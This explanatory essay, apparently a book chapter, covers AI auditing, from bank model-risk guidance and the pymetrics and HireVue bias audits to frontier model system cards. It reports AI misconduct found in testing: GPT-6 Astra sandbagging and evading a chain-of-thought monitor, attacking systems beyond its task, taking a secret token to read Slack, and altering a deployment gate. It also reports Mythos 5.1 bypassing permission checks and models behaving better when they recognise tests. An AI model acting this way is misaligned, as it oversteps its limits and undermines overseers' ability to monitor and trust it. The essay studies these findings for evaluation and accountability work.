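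The guidance is much weaker in other ways. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the third regulator involved, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, as saying that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism." The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, whereas RiskTemplate's *SR 11-7 Just Got Replaced After 15 Years* (2026) gives the earlier threshold as $1 billion. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that it also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. The guidance therefore covers validating a model that scores loan applications, but not a chatbot that discusses loans with customers.

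RiskTemplate adds that insurers and financial technology firms voluntarily copied SR 11-7 because it was the most concrete document available. Developers of general-purpose models have nothing as established, although the internal teams promised in the White House accord would play a similar role.

### Capability thresholds for GPT-6 Astra

These developers publish much of their internal assessment in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model and describes the model's tests and their results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, is a good example because the model crossed a threshold that no earlier OpenAI model had reached.

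OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. Each has a High and a Critical threshold, and a model that crosses either needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cyberattacks, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for self-improvement.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

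OpenAI first ran Astra on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks, and it scored 100%. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On this version, Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

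This evidence is strong because it is mostly working attacks on real software, but it comes from a handful of targets, and the threshold refers to "many" systems. OpenAI had to judge how far the results would generalise, and it chose the more cautious answer, which delayed its product.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

A capability test measures what a model did during the test. The model might do more with better instructions, more time, extra tools or further training, so OpenAI describes its scores as a lower bound. Elicitation is the effort to get the score as close as possible to the model's real ability. OpenAI tried various prompts and supporting software, but it had trained Astra to refuse dangerous questions, which complicated the effort.

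OpenAI dealt with this by reporting each biology score twice, the second time counting every refusal as a correct answer. The thresholds in these three tests come from the performance of human experts:

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Repairing faulty lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
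| Practical know-how behind biological threats | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

In the last row, the conclusion depends entirely on how refusals are scored. The two scores correspond to 38 and 54 right answers out of 60, and the threshold is 48. Astra would reach it if it could correctly answer ten of the 16 questions it refused. OpenAI assumed it could answer all 16. That probably overstates Astra's ability, but it is better to overestimate than underestimate when deciding whether to add safeguards.

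A developer can also test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes such "helpful-only" versions, which have no safeguards. Anthropic also lets some of the outside evaluators it engages test the model without its harmlessness training. Outsiders who have only the public product can't do this, so they are more likely to mistake a refusal for ignorance.

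Sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test, is harder to deal with. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second model, used as a monitor, then checked for signs of sandbagging in Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging in secret.

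Astra was following instructions in this experiment, so the result shows what it can do, not what it tends to do. But Kovacs reports that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed Astra holding back during internal red teaming, which makes the worry less theoretical. A low score on a dangerous-capability test is weaker evidence of safety than it was one or two models ago.

### Testing the safeguards and the model's conduct

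A capable model can be safe to release if its safeguards work. On a set of prompts designed to extract help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The gap probably overstates Astra's advantage somewhat, because OpenAI generates its fixed jailbreak tests by attacking earlier models. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts in those tests from an attacking model it had kept out of training.

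Gray Swan tested the model against 1,810 attacks hidden in material that an agent might read while it works. With 15 attempts per scenario, an attack succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would overstep its instructions when nobody was attacking it:

| What the model did in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
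| Tried to get round a second model that had blocked its command | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around an access error or similar barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked systems outside its assigned hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in workplace software | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI wrote the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so it couldn't have trained the model to pass them. It designed the third after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. All four tests put the models in deliberately awkward situations, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often the same behavior occurs in ordinary use.

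To estimate misbehaviour under conditions closer to real work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past sessions. Each model received the conversation up to the last turn and wrote a new last turn, while another model simulated the responses of the software tools. A monitor then graded each new turn from 0 to 4 for misbehaviour. It gave 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's a grade of 3 or above, meaning conduct that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to.

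Astra's rate is only 0.063%, but the cases were not trivial. When a user asked for help with duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another case, it rewrote a script that had allowed only code from the main branch to go live.

OpenAI checked whether its replays were realistic by having GPT-5.6 Sol try to distinguish them from the original sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol picked Astra's replay as the real session 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. This result is fairly convincing, though OpenAI made both the model that produced the replays and the model that judged them.

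### The decision to release

OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and released the model two days later with conditions. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. Accounts that looked risky got a version that refused more requests, and automated systems monitored every session in which the model used tools.

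However, Astra's chain of thought had become a less reliable guide to what it was doing, partly because it was often very short. Astra had also become better at controlling what it wrote there. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens (word fragments), it followed instructions, such as avoiding certain words, 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked to think about something else while answering a history question, it described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug and still answered correctly.

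This matters because the monitors rely partly on reading that reasoning. OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it respected restrictions more reliably than its predecessor. The argument is reasonable if the tests of the model's conduct are sound, but if they are flawed, weaker monitoring also makes the flaws harder to find.

### What insiders can see, and when

An outsider couldn't have run most of these tests. The replays needed thousands of employees' coding sessions and the files they were working on. OpenAI could also compare versions of Astra from different points in training, and found that the model's control over its chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. An outsider who tests only the finished model can detect this ability but can't tell when it appeared. Raji and colleagues noted in 2020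 that outsiders often can't access intermediate models and training data because companies protect them as trade secrets.

Insiders can also read a model's full chain of thought, which companies rarely show customers and may not share even with invited testers. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 on one measure because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning.

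Problems are generally cheaper to fix when staff find them early. If the smile detector works badly for older people, a team that notices this in the datasheet can add photographs before training. After launch, the company has to update every booth, and some customers have already had a bad experience. If the team drops the child abuse tool at the scoping stage, it loses little more than a proposal, and no family has suffered from a wrong score.

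The saving shrinks as release approaches, because by the time a finished general-purpose model fails a test, the company has spent the training budget and may have promised the product to customers. OpenAI still acted on some late findings about Astra. It paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and held back some larger runs until it had set stricter rules. A large run restarted on 28 August.

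### Pressure, unclear thresholds and selective publication

Raji and colleagues warn that safety standards can slip when business interests compete with them. This is hard to prove in a particular case because companies rarely record that they cut a test short to meet a launch date, but the short testing periods for Astra suggest it may have happened there. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning for only two of them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did not complete its planned tests of whether monitors could catch Astra misbehaving as an agent. OpenAI could have given them more time to gather better evidence, though its two-week pause shows that it will sometimes accept a delay.

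Companies also set their own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company can have good reasons to update a threshold, for instance when a test has become too easy. But if the threshold has changed, a model staying below it gives readers little reassurance.

Some results don't lead to a clear decision. On a test of running covert influence campaigns, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy for models and its targets were simulated people. Both objections are fair, but Anthropic chose the test, and a threshold does little to constrain a developer if a score in that range can be judged inconclusive.

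Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported in September that the company's measures did not show AI doubling the pace of its development work in a sustained way. In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly up to three times. Anthropic then decided that its next model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the relevant threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed with that decision and also complained that Anthropic had not explained what biology score would trigger the next threshold.

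Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's judgements are usually good. But when the estimate is 1.9 and the plausible range includes 3, the company can't tell from measurement whether the figure has reached 2. It has to decide whether to require proof of danger or proof of safety, and Cen and Alur want auditors to make that choice of presumption openly.

Companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI's card contains plenty of unflattering material, including the loss of monitorability. Six days after release, OpenAI expanded its warnings that zero failures in a test don't prove a model reliable, and it removed a chart it considered confusing. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health test because it had set up the test incorrectly. OpenAI deserves credit for listing the changes publicly, but people who read the card at launch saw fewer caveats and some wrong numbers.

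### Models that recognise a test

Good behaviour in a test is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way elsewhere, and models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had found were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

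More realistic tests reduce models' awareness of being tested but don't eliminate it. In OpenAI's replays of employees' coding tasks, Astra showed this awareness 9.6% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 2.8%. In the original sessions, which came from several models, the rate was 0.76%.

These figures count only what the models wrote down. Anthropic also looks for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity. According to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, the company found that this April 2026 model showed internal signs of recognizing a possible test, without writing so, in about 29% of transcripts. For later models, Anthropic reported a stricter measure, the share of transcripts in which recognition seemed to affect something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives this share as 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5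 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

How much does this distort a test? Suppose a model misbehaves at rate m when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises a share r of the tests, the measured rate will be

measured rate = (1 − r) × m

A tester could accept the error when r is 50%. The true rate is then twice the measured rate, and only 500 of 1,000 clean runs are informative, so the upper bound from the rule of three rises from 0.3% to 0.6%.

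But this assumes that the model recognises tests at random, and it probably doesn't. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tests contain a planted shortcut, and that the model would take it in 20 of them if it didn't recognise them as tests. If the shortcuts look artificial, the model may recognise exactly those 100 tests. The tester would then see no misbehaviour and a recognition rate of only 10%, which sounds harmless. The tester needs to know whether the model recognises the tests in which it would otherwise misbehave, and the overall recognition rate doesn't show that.

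A better experiment changes whether the model believes it is being tested and measures the effect on its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave Claude models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, with and without an opening line saying the environment was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The extra line might also have acted as a warning, like those in Kouremetis's experiment. If the effect is real, though, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised as a test would understate its cheating about fivefold.

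cheema's complaint about the Mythos 5.2 system card is that Anthropic reported how often recognition mattered but gave little or no estimate of how much it changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The direction isn't obvious. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets beyond its task in 60 of 499 runs, for example by slipping malicious code into other people's software projects. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake and sometimes noticed mistakes in the simulation, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody would get hurt. In earlier security incidents, however, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting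 out of bounds.

The AISI result also contrasts with OpenAI's own test, in which Astra never attacked systems outside its assigned task. The two tests created different incentives to misbehave, and Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's test was a poor predictor of its result on AISI's.

OpenAI tried to account for test recognition by dropping every replayed task in which either model had shown awareness of a test. On the remaining tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is probably the best evidence in the card that Astra really is better behaved. But the filter catches only awareness that a model states, and Astra writes down less of its reasoning and can control more of it.

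### Use inside the company comes first

Most of this testing leads up to public release, but a developer's own staff usually start using a model earlier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions that, before release, the models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. An agent used inside a developer may also have access to more sensitive assets than a customer's agent, such as the company's code, monitoring tools and the weights of other models.

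A check before public release comes early enough if the danger is what people might ask a model to do, but it can come too late if the model might do damage on its own initiative. OpenAI makes this distinction in explaining why the Critical rating required safeguards during Astra's development as well as at launch. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an OpenAI evaluation, so withholding public release would not have prevented the break-in.

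Both companies have therefore added earlier checks. According to jc-aiwiki, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while staff ran about a dozen quick assessments. The staff attacked the model to see whether it would steal its own weights, and replayed a week of real internal requests under monitoring. OpenAI now requires alignment tests before a model like Astra goes into internal use, followed by a period of restricted access. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet the new rules.

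A day is very little time, since Apollo found three days too short for firm conclusions. Even a longer check before internal use would miss part of the risk, because models already run code and use tools during training. Developers therefore have to rely on monitoring and isolation to limit the damage. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. An outside tester also caught the model using a flaw in its isolated environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity.

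### Making internal results useful to outsiders

Supporters of internal assessment can reply that its records can be shared with outsiders. Raji and colleagues wanted each stage to leave a "transparency trail" that third parties could later use in their own audits. Medical device manufacturers already do something similar. US law requires them to document how they designed a device and dealt with its risks, so that an auditor can follow the process afterwards.

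System cards have begun to serve this purpose. Anthropic had published enough for cheema to identify a missing measurement and Mowshowitz an unexplained threshold. But publishing a result doesn't make it verifiable. A reader of OpenAI's card can confirm from the flag counts, 34 and 73, that Astra had 53% fewer flags, but can't tell how many serious cases the monitor missed in both models. That would require someone outside OpenAI to examine a sample of the unflagged sessions.

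Records are also more convincing if the company set the threshold and the method before it saw the results, kept the failed runs, and identified the exact version of the model it tested. An outsider could check all of this without repeating the tests, which is how indirect verification works in a compliance audit.

Like Gray Swan, OpenAI keeps some test items private, including its 60 questions on biological threats. Astra's perfect score on the public ExploitBench shows why a developer might want to do this. Publishing the biological questions could also help someone plan an attack. For the most dangerous capabilities, verification will mostly depend on letting selected outsiders see the material in confidence.

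## Collaborative audits by invited outsiders

Companies showed confidential material to selected outsiders years before GPT-6 Astra. In the best-documented case, the hiring software company pymetrics gave its source code to four computer scientists from Northeastern University in 2020 and paid the university for an audit.

Pymetrics screens job applicants with short games adapted from psychological experiments. For each job, 50 to 100 of the employer's best current staff usually play the games, and pymetrics trains a model to distinguish their play from other people's. The model then recommends applicants who play like those employees. Before using a model, pymetrics tests it on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 earlier players who had stated their sex and race. If the impact ratio is too low to satisfy the four-fifths rule, pymetrics trains another model, and if it can't find one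 that passes, it deploys none.

### What the contract allowed

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes a "cooperative audit". Northeastern and pymetrics signed a contract in March 2020 that set the scope. The Northeastern team would check pymetrics's claim that its way of building models satisfies the four-fifths rule. The team agreed beforehand not to question the choice of that rule, the list of groups, or the decision to test for bias only after training, and not to examine combinations of groups, such as Black women. Within those limits, it wrote five questions and kept them secret from pymetrics, which knew only that the team would look at how the company trained and tested its models and might use fake data.

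The team spent a day with pymetrics's staff and read internal manuals. It then received eight "notebooks", the files in which the company's data scientists write and run the code for each model. One was a blank template, and seven were from finished client jobs. Pymetrics picked five of the seven at random from recent work, and a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. The seventh came with the data behind its model, and the team spent most of its time on that notebook. At the end, the team watched a data scientist build and deploy a model, to check that the company really worked this way. The audit took three months, according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022).

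Pymetrics paid through a grant to the university, and all the money arrived before the team handed over its findings. Wilson signed an agreement not to work for a competitor. That agreement, the contract and the budget are now public on *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson's web page about the case. The team could publish its results whether or not they were flattering, but it first had to give pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. Pymetrics could review drafts, but the team had the final say, though it could not publish the company's code, data or manuals. At pymetrics's request, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues removed from their full report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, a section explaining how the company trains its models.

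### Five questions and their answers

| Question | How the team checked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Read the code | Yes, for all seven groups of sex and race |
| Do the models use sex or race as an input? | Read the code and the training data | No |
| Could a client's bad data get a biased model past the test? | Fed the software manipulated data | Not in any attempt |
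| Could staff release a biased model? | Examined the review procedure | The software allowed it, but a second data scientist had to review each model |
| Does the preparation of the data distort the bias test? | Changed the method for filling gaps and tested again | No substantial effect |

For the third question, the team imagined a dishonest client who might have one employee play the games 50 times and invent performance records for 50 people. Every path through the code still led to the bias test. The software could not find a model that passed with some of the manipulated data, so the process stopped, but it removed the bias with the rest.

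The fourth answer is less reassuring, because nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from skipping the bias test and uploading the model. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions, which a colleague reviewed. Wilson and colleagues considered this reasonable protection, since a biased model could get through only if two people were careless or dishonest.

The fifth question best shows the value of inside access. Some players skip a game or part of one, and pymetrics filled the gaps with the median value for all players. The team found that some groups had more gaps than others and that groups often played differently, so the median might be a poor substitute for some of them. Even if an outsider had learned this, they could only have suspected a problem, not tested for it. The team replaced the median with other methods and recalculated the impact ratios.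 The ratios barely changed, and the model still passed the four-fifths rule even when only the top fifth of scores counted as a pass. The team could test a possible cause by changing one step and checking whether the outcome changed, which ProPublica could not do with COMPAS.

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the exclusions and their assumption that the company had acted in good faith. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) interprets the result as a sign that pymetrics met its commitments on all five questions.

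### The quarrel over money and scope

Others were much more critical, including the researchers who wrote the open letter against calling this a third-party audit. They could point out that pymetrics provided funding and employed four of the paper's eight authors. Critics also blamed the conference that published the paper. They thought a field that studies corporate power needed stronger rules on conflicts of interest than a requirement to disclose funding.

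Wilson and colleagues had expected complaints that pymetrics paid for the audit. They replied that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, only people who could afford to work for free would do them, and that graduate students had done part of this one. Because pymetrics paid in advance, it couldn't withhold the fee if the results were bad. They also wrote that pymetrics's staff had contributed to the paper's background, design and discussion but had not altered the methods or results. The four academics wrote the full report alone.

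Payment in advance deals with the crudest form of pressure, but not with the auditor's hope of a second contract or the company's freedom to choose a more lenient auditor next time. Publishing the contract doesn't remove the conflict of interest either, but it lets readers judge how serious the conflict was, which few other audits of AI systems allow.

The auditors defended the audit's scope on the grounds that US regulators had proposed both the four-fifths rule and the groups. If pymetrics chose a less accurate model to be fair to groups that the regulators don't recognise, it might face a legal dispute. The auditors also argued that an audit needs a standard the company has already committed to, since otherwise nobody can say what passing means. This defence is partly persuasive, but the more serious gap is probably that the auditors, for lack of expertise, didn't examine whether the games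 predict how well anyone does a job. A model that rejected people more or less arbitrarily, but in equal proportions across the groups, could therefore have passed.

The sample was small too. Pymetrics had more than 600 active client projects between January and October 2020, and the team saw notebooks from seven. Apart from one that pymetrics had heavily modified for a client, they all used the same code. If the five random picks were typical, the highest share of deviating projects that would still produce five clean ones at least one time in twenty is

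(1 − p)⁵ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.45

The true share was surely far lower, because pymetrics's staff all started from the same template. But no one could conclude this from the five notebooks without knowing how the company worked.

### What happened to real applicants

The audit also left out the yearly checks that pymetrics ran on how its models treated real applicants. Other researchers later obtained data on real applicants. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.2 million applications that pymetrics's models had scored between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

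Together, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The resulting impact ratio of 0.90 appears acceptable, and pymetrics's own researchers had published a similar result. But when Bommasani and colleagues analyzed each position separately, 10.6% of positions with enough data had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. About 26% of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

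Pooling can easily hide this. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. The model for one job recommends 30 of the Black applicants and 60 of the white ones, and the model for the other does the reverse. Each group ends up with 90 recommendations out of 200, so the overall ratio is 1, even though the ratio for each job is 0.5. Pymetrics seems to have known this, since Wilson and colleagues quote an instruction in a company manual to test every combination of position and location separately.

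These findings don't show that the 2020 audit was wrong. It established that the code tested each model on the bias group, but applicants for a particular job can differ from that group. Wilson and colleagues had said they couldn't directly check how representative the group was, and had pointed to the yearly checks as the safeguard. Some positions may also have used customised models, which the audit didn't cover. Still, an employer who read "passed" as a promise about its own applicants would have been relying on something nobody had examined. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), from a June 2023 compliance audit of the same product under New York's hiring law, also covered governance and risk assessment.

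The newer figures also have limits. About 60% of applicants had not stated their race, and the researchers couldn't see what employers did with the recommendations. A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate an employer, but it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law.

Pymetrics's help also made possible an experiment that no outsider could have run alone. The company ran 495 of its models on a random sample of 1,000 past applicants, as if each had applied for every job, and got usable results for 939. Each of the 939 was recommended by at least 52 models. Real applicants apply for far fewer jobs. Of those who had applied for ten, pymetrics's models rejected 4% every time, more than chance would predict. An audit of one employer's model could not have found this, because the harm comes from many employers using the same supplier.

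The terms were better than in 2020. Pymetrics had 30 days to review the paper and could demand the removal only of confidential information. It had no veto, but it could end the agreement at a month's notice. The university had to delete the data when access expired at the end of 2025, so nobody can now use that copy to check the analysis. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other companies from sharing data. A voluntary system probably wouldn't survive many papers like theirs, and the researchers suggest that legislators consider making access compulsory.

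### HireVue and the press release

HireVue's audit, from about the same time, led to a dispute over publicity. HireVue, which sold video interviews and assessments that score candidates, used the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) notes that the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, a well-known critic of algorithmic decisions, founded ORCAA. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers HireVue's ready-made assessments for campus and early-career hires.

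In a press release on 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) quoted the conclusion of ORCAA's audit that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues." Further down, HireVue explained that ORCAA had audited an assessment for early-career candidates "as a representative use case". A hurried reader could easily have concluded that an independent expert had cleared all of HireVue's products. HireVue also announced in the release that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces.

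Alex Engler wrote in Fast Company that the audit "supposedly exonerated" HireVue's algorithms. Low (2021) reposted the article in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable* and added that bias is especially hard to prove or rule out when neither the company nor its auditor reveals the assumptions behind an algorithm.

The critics had good reason to be suspicious. One assessment can represent the others only if HireVue built and tested them all in much the same way, and "as advertised" makes the company's own claims the standard. ORCAA's report was also less favorable than the quotation suggests, since it describes steps that HireVue was taking in response to the findings.

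HireVue also controlled who could read the report. A short notice, *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021), sent readers to HireVue for a copy, and HireVue made them accept a non-disclosure agreement. Anyone who wanted to argue publicly that the press release overstated the findings would have had to worry about quoting those findings. Wilson's team put its report on its own website, where pymetrics could not withdraw it.

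Kevin Parker, HireVue's chief executive at the time, later told HR Brew that the field had no common vocabulary. HireVue, pymetrics and a chatbot company called Humanly all said they had undergone an AI audit. In Humanly's case, an outside firm had checked the chatbot for language that might cause offence.

### Borrowing a model before release

Outside evaluators of general-purpose models rarely get to read the developer's code. Typically, a research organisation or government institute signs a confidentiality agreement and gets access to a nearly finished model for a limited time. The evaluator runs its own tests and reports to the developer, and the public reads a summary in the system card.

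Invited auditors can have very little time with a system. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, while Wilson's team had a summer to audit much simpler models with 64 input features.

Apollo put little weight on the low rates of misbehaviour it found, partly because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested. The obvious next step would have been to make the tests more realistic and run them again, but that can easily take longer than the three days Apollo had. On such a short visit, an evaluator mostly has to use the tests it brings. The Northeastern team, by contrast, could ask pymetrics for more data when its first results raised new questions.

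OpenAI published Apollo's findings in its own system card, so it controlled the date and the surrounding text. Readers can look up who had final say over the pymetrics report, but Brundage and colleagues found that contracts for pre-release tests are seldom public, so for most of these tests readers have to judge from what was published. In Apollo's case the signs are fairly good, because OpenAI included Apollo's doubts about the reassuring numbers, which a company that wanted only praise would be unlikely to do.

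The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra sometimes attacked systems outside its task, which OpenAI's own test had missed. This result is easier to trust than a finding of no problems would have been, because neither the institute nor OpenAI had much reason to exaggerate it. But the institute didn't finish all its planned tests, and OpenAI released the model anyway. An invited evaluator can report that it ran out of time, but it usually can't make the developer delay the release.

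### Testing a competitor's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic acted as outside testers for each other, each running its own in-house safety tests on the other's models. They published the results that August. The models were already on the market, and both companies switched off some of the safeguards around them so that the tests could run.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help users do harm. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models declined far less often but got more answers wrong. The Claude models were also less resistant to jailbreaks than o3.

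A competitor has some advantages as an examiner. Its staff know how such models go wrong because they build them, and the other company can't have trained on its private tests. It also has little commercial reason to flatter a rival, so when Anthropic reports that an OpenAI model did as well as its own or better, the finding deserves more weight than the same statement from OpenAI would.

But the two companies were testing each other at the same time, and each knew the other was about to publish, which could have led both to soften their criticism. They also share an interest in showing that AI companies can check one another without a regulator, and they may have the same blind spots. A test that one company designed around its own models may not work properly on another company's, so small differences between the two sets of results mean little. The models were already public, so no finding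 could have delayed their release.

### When the evaluator is a government body

A government institute looks like the ideal invited outsider because it doesn't need the developer's fees and has no competing product to sell. In the United States, the job belongs to the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISSI evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities, and has a role in the administration's framework for testing them before release.

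On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, and to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

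ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, cites two former officials who said staff at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

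Critics quoted in the story fear that officials could change or tone down the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. OpenAI, whose models the centre would test, has asked policymakers to give the centre more support.

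Nobody has produced evidence that the White House altered a finding. The reporting line still matters because the White House has its own interest in the results. It wants American companies to lead in AI, and in September it signed a voluntary safety accord with several of the developers concerned, so a bad result would embarrass both sides. It could also push for harsher findings against a company that had fallen out with the administration. Most rules for auditors try to secure independence from the developer, but that doesn't protect against either problem.

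A government evaluator may also depend on the developer. Under President Biden, the leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the centre. Like Apollo, an evaluator with no legal right to a model has to stay on good terms with the company that provides it.

Ending publication of CAISSI's reports is probably more damaging than the new reporting line. ABC News compares the centre with the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the data. If an official softened a crash-test result, a carmaker's rivals or an independent engineer could notice. If CAISSI's reports are unpublished, nobody outside the government and the companies could tell whether a finding had changed before it reached the White House.

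## Evaluators working inside the company

A government institute that could only send prompts to a model would miss some risks, even if it published every result. The damage an agent can do inside an AI company depends partly on what the company lets it access, whether anyone is watching, and how quickly they react, so the same model could pose very different risks at two companies.

Suppose a company's monitors cover 95% of what its agents do and recognise 80% of the harmful actions they see. Filters pass 90% of those alarms to staff, who read half of them in time to prevent damage. The company then stops

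0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.50 ≈ 0.34

or about a third of the harmful actions. Someone with only API access to the model can't measure any of these four numbers. The company's own figures can mislead too. It could truthfully report that its monitors cover 99.9% of agent activity, and the other 0.1% might be the one experiment in which agents misbehave.

Training is also hard to judge from outside. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that a model may show signs of working against its developer midway through training but no visible ones by the end, perhaps because it has learned to phrase its reasoning innocently. They cite research on OpenAI's o3, whose stated awareness of being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds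 that tests of the finished version may come too late to catch risks from internal use.

Evaluators can see more if they work inside the company. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. They could work remotely, but Charnock and colleagues prefer the developer's offices, partly for security. Remote access may mean sending credentials over the internet, whereas evaluators on site can use a company laptop in a supervised room. They can also ask an engineer about a strange result.

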